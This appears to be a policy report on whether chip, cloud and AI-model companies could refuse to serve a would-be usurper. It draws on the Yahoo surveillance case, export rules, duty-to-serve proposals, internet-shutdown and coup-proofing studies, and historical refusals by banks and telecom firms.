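In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence require communications companies to help collect the messages of people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused. In November the government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, and in April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply.

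Yahoo wanted to wait for its appeal, but the courts would not let it. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. On those terms, the running total would have been:

| Weeks of refusal | Total fines |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.75 million |
| 4 | $26 million |
| 8 | $446 million |
| 12 | $7.2 billion |

The last figure is about equal to Yahoo's revenue for 2008. The company complied in May 2008, before it had paid anything and before the appeal court ruled for the government in August.

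A company's size gives it almost no protection against a fine that keeps doubling. A company with ten times Yahoo's revenue would have reached the same point a little over three weeks later, and three companies of Yahoo's size would have gained about 11 days by merging. The belief that a large integrated company can outlast a government assumes that the government's pressure stays roughly constant.

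Secrecy cut Yahoo off from other sources of support. It could not tell its customers or the press what it was resisting, and its lawyers had to argue without seeing some of the government's evidence. Competitors that had received directives could not learn from the court that another company was contesting one. In Cason and Mui's experiments, joint resistance depended heavily on a signal from the other player, which the law prohibited in this case. The appeal court published its opinion in January 2009 without Yahoo's name, which became public in 2013. The public learned of the fines only when the government released much of the file in September 2014.

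In the Yahoo case, a recognised government used a law that judges upheld, so the case doesn't show what would happen in a coup. It does show that a company refusing alone can have some effect, since Yahoo held out for about six months, but it could do so because the government went to court and waited for a ruling. Congress rewrote the power in July 2008, and in 2024 extended it to more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Such directives can be used to obtain the messages that people send to an AI model, but they can't make a company supply chips or train a model.

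### Sanctions and export licences

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a US president who has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad can impose sanctions that freeze a party's property and ban Americans from dealing with it. Chip, cloud and model companies must then cut that party off, even if they disagree. A usurper can't use this power to obtain computing, but could use it to deny services to an opposition group or a newspaper with foreign connections.

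The law also allows a freeze while officials are still investigating. The Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, in February 2006, and a federal judge found in August 2009 that this had violated the charity's constitutional rights. A company whose bank accounts were frozen for three and a half years would probably go out of business before the court ruled.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses export licences to control sales of advanced chips abroad, but for years it did not control cloud services. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in another country.

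BIS closed this gap in stages. In January 2026 it published a rule in the Federal Register that made certain licence applicants list their remote users from China and seven other places. Guidance from May by BIS (2026) still let genuine data centre operators carry on with existing activities. Then on November 19 a much stricter rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) sets out its main terms:

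- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Large" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
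- The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips.
- Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The threshold is low enough to matter for surveillance as well as training. In the earlier example, each copy of a model needs eight chips, so 760 chips would run 95 copies.

This gives officials more to bargain with, though it doesn't oblige a chip company to serve the American government. A company with pending licence applications has a reason to stay on good terms with the executive branch. If officials deny an application, the company has little recourse, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule removed the export classification for model weights, so a developer that exports no hardware is less exposed to this pressure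 than its suppliers.

The rule also gives chip companies a reason to find out who uses their chips after the sale, but it addresses the customer's nationality, not what the customer is doing. The executive overturned much of a 17-year-old position in less time than a court usually needs to schedule a hearing. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS filed it on November 16 and it took effect three days later, while the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment.

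### What protects a company that refuses

The simplest protection is the freedom to decline a contract. An American company may turn down any government customer unless a law compels it to accept. It can do this without a judge's permission, whereas the other protections all require a court to act.

A company can make two free speech arguments. The first is that officials punished it for its opinions. TechNet relies here on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their power over private businesses to suppress speech they dislike. Companies in every layer can make this argument, but it is stronger for one that explained its refusal in public than for one that quietly let a contract lapse. The second argument is that forced retraining would make a developer express values it rejects. Rozenshtein regards that question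 as unsettled, and a company that sells processors would find the argument difficult to make.

Due process entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a risk. Administrative law requires officials to stay within their statute and give reasons, and courts have become more sceptical of agencies that claim broad powers based on vague wording. Rozenshtein points to the Supreme Court's recent decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same 1977 law as most sanctions. These protections work best against hasty officials, because a patient usurper with good lawyers can give notice, document the reasons and cite a plausible threat.

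### When the president controls the executive or ignores the courts

A president who has lost an election remains the lawful president until noon on January 20, about 11 weeks after the vote. Until then all these powers are available, and a company that disobeys an order breaks the law unless a court intervenes. The best-known precedent suggests that a court might act in time. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, which would be most of the 11 weeks. The ruling ended the seizure because Truman obeyed it and returned the mills at once.

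Courts depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders, since the federal marshals are part of the Justice Department. This matters more when a usurper wants to punish a company than when the usurper wants to use it. If a court cancels a company's exclusion from government contracts and the agencies still won't buy from it, the company gains very little. A ruling against an order to supply is more useful, because the company still controls the service. A developer that runs its own model can keep the government's account closed, and the president then has to send people to take over the machines and find staff willing to operate them. Those people also know from the ruling that the order is illegal, and Dragu and Polborn think this kind of shared signal helps officials refuse together.

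One court ruling can cover every company, which changes the odds of stopping a usurper. Suppose each company wants to refuse with probability 0.3, the government orders all of them to supply, and courts block such orders half the time. If each layer (chips, cloud and AI models) has a sole supplier, the companies stop the usurper 33% of the time when one ruling decides every case and 39% of the time when the cases are independent. With three rivals in each layer, a single ruling is better, at 3.9% against 1.0%, because all three rivals in a layer must refuse and one ruling protects them all. Companies in a competitive layer therefore have good reason to bring one case together. If the president ignores the courts and can seize the service, all four figures fall to zero.

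### Britain

British law involves a judge earlier in the process. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can order a communications company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, but a judicial commissioner must approve the notice before it takes effect. The company is not allowed to disclose the notice. A 2024 amendment also bars a company from weakening the government's access while the company is challenging a notice. One option is to withdraw a feature, as Apple did in February 2025 when it stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage, after press reports that the government had demanded access.

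The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows British ministers to make emergency regulations to requisition property, which could include a data centre. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. They can't ban strikes, so technicians keep some power to stop work, just as American engineers remain free to resign.

The main weakness is Parliament's supremacy. British courts can strike down a minister's regulations but not an Act of Parliament, so a prime minister with a loyal majority could pass a law that compels AI companies to serve. An American president would need both houses of Congress, and the courts could still strike down the law. But a prime minister who has lost the support of the House of Commons is in a much weaker position than a president who has lost an election, because the Commons can also remove the prime minister.

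### A duty to serve and a right to refuse

Proposals to break up the AI industry are mostly meant to reduce market power, but some include rules that would weaken a company's right to refuse. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) draw on the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. They would separate cloud companies from the models and applications that run on them, but would let chip and cloud businesses stay together if regulators found that useful. One precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman favor such rules partly because they are easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in.

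Narechania and Sitaraman don't think separation is enough, because a separated platform "can still pick and choose its users" or charge some of them prohibitive prices. They would add a duty to serve all comers, with limited exceptions, at public and uniform prices. This duty could apply to cloud companies, to foundation models, and to chip makers at least while chips are scarce. It would remove the discretion that the many hands argument relies on.

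Two other parts of their programme have a similar effect. Rules that make it easier to move between clouds would help a customer replace a provider that refuses. *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter essay by Sitaraman, also recommends publicly owned cloud infrastructure so that the government doesn't depend on a few private companies. That is sensible purchasing policy, but a usurper in control of the executive would then have data centres managed by government employees.

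A duty to serve would also protect people whom a usurper wants to silence. It would stop a cloud company from closing a newspaper's or opposition party's accounts because the president, or the company's own head, disliked them. If the usurper heads an AI company, equal access for rivals and critics could matter more than the suppliers' right to refuse service.

The obvious compromise is an exception for unlawful use. Rozenshtein describes a similar Pentagon position from 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called in a memorandum for all its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Such an exception covers a president who openly defies an election result after January 20, but not clearly the earlier case of the elected leader who uses an emergency law against journalists.

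The earlier example, in which half of all power grabs are blatant and half are disguised, shows roughly how much that gap matters. Three sole suppliers who were free to refuse blocked the usurper 53% of the time. If the law let them refuse only the blatant plans, they would still block the usurper 45% of the time. The difference is modest because the companies rarely recognised the disguised plans anyway.

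Who applies the exception matters far more. If a regulator has to approve each refusal and the usurper controls the regulator, the 45% falls to zero. An existing exception in American law is of this type, requiring a telephone company to cut off a line used for illegal gambling when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing. No agency under a usurper's control would send such a notice about the government's own account. If a court has to rule first, the company continues service until the ruling. The company keeps its veto only if it can stop service first and defend itself in court later. But a company could then cut off a competitor on the pretext that the competitor's use is unlawful, which is the abuse that Narechania and Sitaraman want to prevent.

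A narrower duty to serve customers would avoid much of this conflict. The duty is mainly meant to protect small businesses from dominant suppliers, and a national government doesn't need that protection. Lawmakers could require companies to serve private customers but let them refuse public agencies. They could also permit published limits on use that apply to every customer, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Such limits would also help against a priority order, because a company could point to its regular terms of sale. A usurper might still buy through a private contractor, so the duty would have to depend on who ultimately uses the service, much as the November chip rule depends on a customer's parent company.

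## Statistical studies: internet shutdowns and divided armed forces

There are no known cases of a usurper trying to enlist AI companies, so nobody can say how often they would give in. But political scientists and network engineers have measured two similar situations in which dividing control might make abuse harder. One is internet shutdowns, which a government can't carry out without the companies that run the network. The number and ownership of these companies vary from country to country. The other is military coups, which an officer can't carry out without soldiers. Some rulers keep several armed forces under separate commands so that no single officer controls them all.

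The comparisons need care because a company that refuses a shutdown order keeps its service running, whereas one that refuses to serve a usurper stops providing it.

| Who wants what | Whose cooperation they need | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| A government wants an internet blackout | All the internet companies, or at least the large ones | Leaves some people online |
| An officer wants power in a country with several armed forces | Enough of the forces to defeat or deter the rest | May start a fight that the officer loses |
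| A usurper wants AI from three competing companies | Any one of them | Sends the usurper to a competitor |
| A usurper wants AI, and each layer has one supplier | All three suppliers | Stops the usurper |

At the refusal rate of 0.3 used earlier, three companies all obey 34% of the time, and at least one obeys 97% of the time. A government that wants a blackout needs all three to obey, but a usurper choosing among rival AI companies needs only one. So if governments usually get their blackouts, competing AI companies should be even easier to overcome.

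In other ways, a usurper can obtain an internet blackout more easily than the use of a large AI model. Soldiers can cut the power to a switching centre if its engineers refuse to shut it down, but running a large AI model requires skilled staff to keep coming to work. However, an internet company can refuse a shutdown by doing nothing, while an AI company must act to stop serving the usurper.

### Who owns the network

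Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, compared 33 national elections held in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Governments disrupted the internet around the time of 10 of them. Their definition of a disruption includes slowing connections and blocking popular services such as WhatsApp, and a disruption counts even if it doesn't involve every internet company in the country.

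For each election, Freyburg and Garbe recorded whether the state owned more than half of at least one internet company, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government committed election violence. They counted even a single small state-owned company because it may run the main cables its competitors rely on, as CamTel does in Cameroon.

At first sight ownership makes no difference. Shutdowns accompanied 6 of the 20 elections in countries with a state-owned company and 4 of the 13 in countries without one, about 30% in each case. A difference appears only after separating autocracies from democracies:

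| Type of country | Elections | Elections with a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, state owns an internet company | 6 | 6 |
| Autocracy, state owns none | 5 | 3 |
| Democracy, state owns an internet company | 14 | 0 |
| Democracy, state owns none | 8 | 1 |

Freyburg and Garbe conclude that state ownership makes shutdowns easier for autocrats. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Shutdowns happened at 9 of the 11 autocratic elections, and the two elections without shutdowns were both among the five without a state-owned company. If ownership had no effect, this would still happen by chance 18% of the time.

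The result also depends on how a few doubtful cases are classified. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, both in the top row of the table, censor the internet so constantly that Freyburg and Garbe found it hard to say whether either had a separate election shutdown, but they counted both as having one. The one democracy with a shutdown is Gabon, which is an autocracy by other well-known measures. Freyburg and Garbe found that the main pattern held when they reclassified Gabon. But if Gabon is reclassified and the two doubtful shutdowns are not counted, the difference between the two groups of autocracies disappears, with shutdowns in 4 out of 6 cases in each.

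Some country labels in the article's main data table are also wrong. The table records a shutdown in Ghana, whose president had publicly ruled one out, and none in the Republic of Congo, whose shutdown the article discusses in detail. The table's totals match the later analysis, so the counts above are probably still correct.

Violence may predict shutdowns better than ownership does. Where the state owned no internet company, a shutdown accompanied all four elections with violence and none of the nine without it. In autocracies that owned a company, shutdowns also accompanied all four peaceful elections. Perhaps private ownership makes a shutdown difficult enough to deter a government that has no urgent reason for one, but does not stop a government in a crisis, which is when a country most needs protection from coups. This reading is little more than a guess, because it rests on just two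 peaceful elections in autocracies without a state-owned internet company.

The study's bigger limitation for AI is that it measures state ownership, not the number of owners. A country with one private internet company gets the same score as a country with eight. Freyburg and Garbe looked more closely at two countries where the internet went down even though the state owned no majority stake. The Republic of Congo had three companies, all private, and its interior minister told them to shut down. Uganda had eight companies. The large ones, including MTN and Airtel, obeyed an order to block social media in February 2016, but Vodafone Uganda's connections kept working.

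Freyburg and Garbe suspect that the identity of private owners matters. A company hoping to expand across Africa, or one whose owner is close to the president, has more reason to obey than one that will face criticism at home in Europe. Operating licences often require companies to shut down service on request, whoever owns them. The link between state ownership and shutdowns may also exist because governments that intend to control communications keep their telephone companies.

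The publicly owned cloud that Sitaraman recommends is the closest equivalent in the AI stack to a state-owned internet company. None of the 14 elections in democracies with a state-owned company had a shutdown, which is reassuring as long as the country stays democratic. Tanzania's 2015 election was one of the 14, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) reports that Tanzanian authorities imposed a five-day blackout during an election in October 2025.

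### Counting the companies at the border

Renesys, a company that monitored internet traffic routes, did count companies. In 2012 it listed every country's domestic companies with a direct connection to a foreign one. James Cowie, its chief technology officer, explained the ranking in an essay republished as Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*

| Companies connected abroad | Risk of disconnection | Number of countries | Examples |
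|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe | 61 | Syria, Libya, Myanmar |
| Fewer than 10 | Significant | 72 | Egypt, Uganda, Iran |
| 10 to about 40 | Fairly low | 58 | India, China, Afghanistan |
| More than 40 | Very low | 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

Cowie describes the count as roughly the number of phone calls, legal orders or attacks it would take to cut a country off. He warns that it can mislead because several companies may rent space on the same cable, especially in countries with fewer than ten such companies.

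The theory behind the ranking assumes that companies decide independently. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of obeying a shutdown order. If they decide independently, two companies both obey 81% of the time, ten all obey 35% of the time, and forty all obey less than 2% of the time. If they all follow the same regulator, the chance that all of them obey is 90%, however many there are.

Egypt was a test of this. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Renesys saw about 3,500 routes to Egyptian networks disappear almost at once, as Cowie (2011), in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, reported that night. Converge Digest's *Renesys* (2011) describes the large companies going offline in rapid succession. CircleID's *Internet in Egypt Offline* (2011) gives a separate count of the routes that each company was announcing to the rest of the world:

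| Company | Routes earlier that week | Routes on 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom Egypt | 775 | 20 |
| LINKdotNET | 774 | 0 |
| Etisalat | 676 | 113 |
| Raya | 217 | 0 |
| Internet Egypt | 102 | 0 |
| Noor | 83 | 85 |
| Vodafone | 41 | 0 |

Nationwide, 26 of 52 networks were still announcing at least one route the next day, but together they had only 11% of the routes. The government achieved most of the shutdown it wanted without reaching every network.

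Vodafone is British and Etisalat is from the United Arab Emirates, so they had very different shareholders, but their Egyptian networks went down together with the rest. Vodafone's Ugandan network stayed up five years later, but the Egyptian case shows that a European owner does not guarantee that a company will refuse to shut down. A shared facility could explain the timing as well as obedience could, and routing records show only that the routes vanished. Either way, having several companies gave Egyptians very little protection that night.

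Noor, the exception in the table, kept all its connections until the evening of 31 January. It served several banks and the Egyptian stock exchange, and on the first night Cowie wondered whether the government had spared it so that the markets could open. In the 2012 essay he wrote instead that the government needed several days to find the last connections. Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't treat Noor's delay as evidence that a company defied the government.

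*Connectivity status for Egypt* (Cowie, 2011) confirmed to other network engineers that the routes began to return at 09:29 UTC on 2 February. Mubarak resigned nine days later even though the companies had done as he asked, so a ruler may need more than the cooperation of suppliers to stay in power.

Afghanistan fits the ranking less well. Cowie placed it in the fairly low risk class and wrote that the government in Kabul was "powerless to turn off the national Internet", because the country relied on several satellite companies and on cables from three neighbours. The Taliban turned off the national internet at about five in the afternoon on 29 September 2025. For 48 hours nobody in the country could go online, make a mobile call or send a text message, according to the United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025).

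Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025) reported that Roshan, Etisalat, Afghan Wireless and Afghan Telecom had warned customers they would suspend service on government orders. This isn't a fair test of the original prediction, because both the government and the network had changed in the thirteen years since the ranking, but it does show at least four companies complying with one order.

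The shared infrastructure that Cowie warned about may have played a part. The United Nations traces the loss of mobile service to the shutdown of the fibre-optic network. Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, found that wired companies lost service for about half an hour that afternoon while two mobile companies stayed online. Half an hour later, every network went offline.

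A shared internet cable helps a ruler who wants a blackout, because there is only one cable to shut off. AI companies similarly share clouds and chip suppliers, but this is an obstacle for a usurper who needs AI to keep running.

Renesys's ranking also covers only one kind of abuse, a government forcing local companies to close their international links. CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, points out that somebody who wants to eavesdrop on traffic or tamper with it could instead take over a few well-chosen targets. For example, a usurper who wants to read the opposition's messages may need to control only the company that carries them.

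### More shutdowns every year

Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners counted 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and a record 313 in 2025, when they affected 52 countries. Myanmar had 95 that year, of which the military regime imposed 76. The Norwegian company Telenor had sold its network there after the 2021 coup. India had 65, Pakistan 20 and Iran 11. Africa had 30 shutdowns in 15 countries, according to Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026). Internet restrictions at elections also continued after the period that Freyburg and Garbe studied. Garbe (2023) reports disruptions at a third of national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2015 and 2020.

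Other counts are much lower. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists 96 shutdowns in 14 countries from January 2025 to early 2026. The gap probably comes from different definitions of a shutdown, so the trend within one series is more informative than either total.

India's 65 shutdowns are consistent with its low-risk place in the 2012 ranking, since Indian officials usually cut off only a state or a district, and a small shutdown needs fewer people to obey. A usurper with a small computing job would also need fewer people to obey.

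Satellite internet lets people bypass local companies, and governments have started to target it. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite services in seven countries in 2025, up from four shutdowns in 2024. An extra supplier based abroad is harder to threaten than a local one, but a government can still jam its signal or confiscate its equipment.

None of these figures measures how often companies obey shutdown orders. Access Now can't count a shutdown that a company quietly talked an official out of, or one that a government never requested because it expected a refusal. Egypt and Afghanistan are famous because the shutdowns worked. Estimating how often companies obey would require a list of all the orders, including those that failed. The studies Freyburg and Garbe call for, which would follow individual companies over time, would be a good start.

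### Several armies under separate command

The political scientist Erica De Bruin studies counterbalancing, in which a ruler who fears a coup by the regular army creates other armed forces outside its chain of command to resist one. These forces can be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia.

For the book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin used more than 2,200 sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). De Bruin included rulers who fell, whereas earlier work had often looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which can't show whether counterbalancing was the reason they survived.

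Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. De Bruin finds that attempts are less likely to succeed against a ruler who counterbalances. To find out why, she examined 16 attempts, 12 of which failed. Counterbalancing could make a plot harder to organise, since commanders of separate forces seldom meet and would attract attention if they did, or it could give some of the forces a reason to fight the plotters. The 16 cases support the second explanation. A presidential guard expects the army to disband it after a coup, and the plotters can't convincingly promise to keep it, because a surviving guard would be a threat to them.

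Counterbalancing doesn't deter coup attempts, and the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force. De Bruin attributes the increase to resentment in the regular army. She finds it when the new force is a militia or an intelligence service, but finds no statistically significant change when it is a presidential guard or a militarised police force.

A ruler therefore faces more attempts, each less likely to succeed, and the net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose, with invented figures, that counterbalancing cuts the chance of success from 50% to 30%. The ruler would be worse off only if attempts became more than two thirds more common. De Bruin thinks the strategy may eventually leave regimes less secure, partly because a coup attempt is more likely to become a civil war when an armed rival opposes it. In the Dominican Republic, for example, the 1965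 attempt led to civil war, whereas the 1963 coup had been bloodless.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Rulers create new forces when they expect a coup, so the danger may have caused the new force. De Bruin accepts that the data can't rule this out. A government that can pay for several forces may also be richer or better organised in ways that would defeat a coup even with a single force. De Bruin checked one such alternative, military strength, and found it only weakly related to either counterbalancing or the outcome of coups. Plotters who move against counterbalanced rulers may also be more desperate or careless than most, and would fail anywhere.

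Researchers who measure the forces differently get different answers. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, summarises several of them:

- Powell (2012) found no significant link between the number of effective ground forces and either the attempting or the success of coups, but found fewer attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces existed.
- Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations, beyond which the likelihood of coups rises again.
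- De Bruin's own articles support an effect on success but none on attempts.

Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical. Coups became rarer in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, but an individual ruler's risk of falling to one over a long period in office stayed the same, even in autocracies that took precautions. The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, wanted to see how her result on coup success would change under older measures of counterbalancing, which would be a useful check. For now, the claim that divided forces make coups fail is reasonable and supported by good case evidence, but the claim that they deter attempts is weak.

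### From soldiers to suppliers

De Bruin's finding applies best to a power grab by the head of an AI company. Rival companies would then be in the position of the presidential guard. They could expect the new ruler to favour one company and ruin the others, and would find it hard to believe a promise to leave them alone. They would therefore have a stronger self-interested reason to resist than they have in Diekmann's game or Weingast's.

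De Bruin says that her book is about traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, not about rulers who seize more power for themselves. When a president refuses to leave office, the guard takes orders from the usurper. Separate forces may then help the president, who can call on whichever one is still loyal if the army refuses. A president could use a friendly AI company in the same way, and could also pay companies in advance so that they need not trust promises about what will happen afterwards.

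A guard regiment that opposes a coup can also physically block the plotters from reaching the palace, while a cloud company with rivals can only send the customer elsewhere. Divided armies therefore provide better evidence about a stack with one supplier in each layer than about a stack with three in each.

The danger in the first year may also apply to attempts to break up integrated companies. An army that sees a rival force being armed has a reason to act before the rival is ready. Similarly, if a legislature gave the head of an integrated AI company two years to sell its cloud and chip businesses, a head who was already thinking of seizing power would have a reason to act before the sale. This is speculation, since most executives would respond by legal means. But it is a reason to keep the transition short and to watch the company more closely until it is over.

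The closest match to counterbalancing is Davidson and colleagues' advice that armed forces use military AI from several developers, so that the other systems could oppose a disloyal one. De Bruin's cases show that human guards oppose coups because they could lose their jobs, their commanders and sometimes their lives. An AI system may have no such stake in the outcome. It will resist only if its developer has trained it to refuse illegitimate orders. If several developers all trained their systems simply to obey, none of those systems would have a reason to oppose the coup.

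## Case reports: earlier refusals by banks, networks and cloud companies

The six cases below show, at least in part, what passed between officials and the companies they needed, which counts of blackouts and coups leave out. In each case, a government or would-be government put pressure on a bank, a network or a cloud company, or used its services. The same questions apply to all six: what the government wanted, who refused, whether a substitute existed, what the refuser suffered for it, and whether the refusal changed the outcome. Only the first two cases, in Berlin and Myanmar, involve a coup. The governments in the other four were elected, so those cases show how much power a refusal has, but not how companies behave towards a usurper.

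### The Reichsbank and the general strike, 1920

On the morning of 13 March 1920, a brigade of about 5,000 right-wing paramilitaries occupied the government quarter of Berlin. Nearly all the senior army commanders had declined to fight them. The elected government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, declared himself chancellor.

During the Kapp Putsch of 1920, Kapp asked the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, for ten million marks. The bank was partly a company and partly a branch of government, with private shareholders but managers appointed by the state. According to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, an extract from a study of nonviolent resistance, the bank's officers replied that the request lacked an authorised signature. The undersecretaries who could have signed had all refused, and the cashier rejected Kapp's own signature as worthless. The Global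 Nonviolent Action Database reports that Kapp's government then ordered its representatives to take the money by force if necessary, and they refused to become "official bank robbers".

Kapp had no other central bank to turn to. Robbery was the only alternative to the bank's consent, and Kapp couldn't find people willing to commit it even with troops all over the city. The form of the refusal probably helped too, because the cashier only had to decide whether the paperwork was valid, not whether Kapp was a legitimate chancellor. Brecht (1966) recalls a similar idea in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*. Brecht, an official at the chancellery, remembered how bare an earlier revolutionary government's decrees had looked without a stamp, so he put all the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat and walked out with them.

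But the bank was only one of many institutions that stopped working for Kapp. The government had called a general strike as it fled, and up to 12 million people joined it. By Monday 15 March, Berlin had no trams, buses or underground trains, and gas, electricity and water were failing. The printers had walked out. Kapp's daughter was supposed to draft the new regime's manifesto but couldn't find a typist or a typewriter, and the text missed the Sunday papers. The regime tried to replace the strikers with a Technical Emergency Corps, sent to restore water and power, and threatened pickets with death. But the strike kept spreading, and Kapp resigned on Wednesday.

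It is hard to say how much the bank contributed. Brecht attributes the collapse equally to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most of the state secretaries, and doesn't mention the bank. German History in Documents and Images mentions it in one sentence, after the strike and the officials. Ten million marks would not have restored the electricity, so the bank's refusal probably only brought forward the end of a failing coup by a little. None of these accounts mentions any punishment of the bank's staff.

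Brecht adds a comparison that is more relevant to chip, cloud and AI model companies than the bank's refusal. In 1920 the constitutional president was telling officials to disobey Kapp, so they knew which side was lawful. Twelve years later, under Papen and then Hitler, the president himself had appointed the new chancellor. Most officials supported the president both times, which in the second case meant serving the chancellor. A cashier who checks only for a valid signature would therefore refuse someone like Kapp but pay a usurper whose signature was valid.

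### A seller that left its network behind: Myanmar, 2021–22

The generals who seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021 could already use the country's telephone networks, because the companies that ran them needed licences and had staff in the country. Telenor, majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers there. It obeyed orders to block websites and then to shut down mobile data, much as Vodafone had in Egypt in 2011. At first Telenor published the orders along with its objections, but within two weeks it said it could no longer do so.

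Telenor would not go as far as allowing live interception. The military wanted every operator to switch on equipment that would let it listen to calls and read messages directly. Reuters reported that summer that the authorities had set the companies a deadline in early July and had forbidden their senior executives to leave the country without permission. On 8 July, Telenor announced that it was selling its whole business in the country. It explained in September that activating the equipment would have conflicted with European and Norwegian sanctions, and that it could not keep operating there without activating it.

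The buyer's identity then changed:

- In July 2021, Telenor agreed to sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company owned by the family of Najib Mikati, a former and soon-to-be prime minister, for $105 million.
- The military government withheld approval and wanted a local owner to be involved.
- M1 brought in Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with interests in fuel and gems and links to the military. It took 80% of the joint company and M1 kept 20%.
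- The authorities approved that arrangement, and the sale closed in March 2022. The network took the name Atom a few months later.
- In January 2024, the US Treasury placed sanctions on Shwe Byain Phyu and its chairman because of their ties to the regime.

Telenor, which had refused to spy for the military, sold its network to a group majority-owned by the military's business associates. The sale also gave the new owners records of who had called whom. Campaigners had asked Telenor to delete these records before it left, but Telenor said that doing so would break local law and endanger its employees. It gave the same reasons for having already handed over some customers' data on the military's orders.

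Telenor wrote off about 6.5 billion kroner, then worth nearly $800 million, on the business two months before agreeing to sell it for an eighth of that amount. Most of the loss came from the coup rather than the refusal, since a network under military rule was worth far less whoever owned it. The refusal gave Telenor's customers some months without live interception on that network, but the military could meanwhile listen to other networks, including one it partly owned.

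Telenor's position was similar to that of the chip company after a sale, but worse. Its exit removed an owner that had objections, while the masts, switches, records and most of the staff stayed. A cloud company that responds to a usurper by selling its local data centres would also leave the chips running. To deny the usurper anything, it would have to move or disable what it owns, and its local employees would face the consequences.

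### Qwest and the phone records, 2001–04

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to collect calls, emails and phone records without warrants. The NSA needed phone companies to provide this data. In May 2006, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had handed over records of tens of millions of customers' calls, while Qwest, the main local phone company in 14 western states, had declined. The newspaper later said it could not confirm the part about Verizon and BellSouth (Truthdig, *USA Today Backs Off Phone Records Story*). The account of Qwest's refusal has held up better, though it has become more complicated.

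According to the newspaper's sources, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take the request to the secret surveillance court. The NSA refused because the court might not agree. It also rejected a suggestion that the attorney general authorise the request in writing. It told Qwest that it was the only large company holding out, and hinted that this could hurt its chances of future classified work. The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, likewise said in a statement quoted by CBS News that Qwest had refused because, without a legal process, the requests violated the privacy rules of the Telecommunications Act. The talks continued under Nacchio's successor until late 2004.

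A secret draft report from 2009 by the NSA's inspector general, which later leaked, covers the same events from the agency's side. It gives the companies letters instead of names:

| Company | What the NSA got |
|---|---|
| A and B | The content of calls from October 2001, with emails and call records by March 2002 |
| C | The content of calls from October 2001, some call records from December 2002 to March 2003, and emails from April 2005 |
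| D | A little email, from April to November 2003 |
| E | Nothing lasting: the chief executive agreed, then the general counsel decided against it |
| F | Nothing: the NSA heard that the chief executive had agreed, but the company stayed out over legal liability |
| G | Nothing: its general counsel wanted outside advice, and the NSA gave up for fear of a leak |

The NSA's requests to seven companies are about the closest thing in these cases to a measurement of r, the chance that a provider refuses. Two of the seven refused, or three if Company G counts as a refusal. Two in seven is 29%, close to the 0.3 used in the earlier arithmetic. But the sample is tiny, the NSA began with companies it already worked with, and it told all of them that taking part was voluntary, which a usurper would not do.

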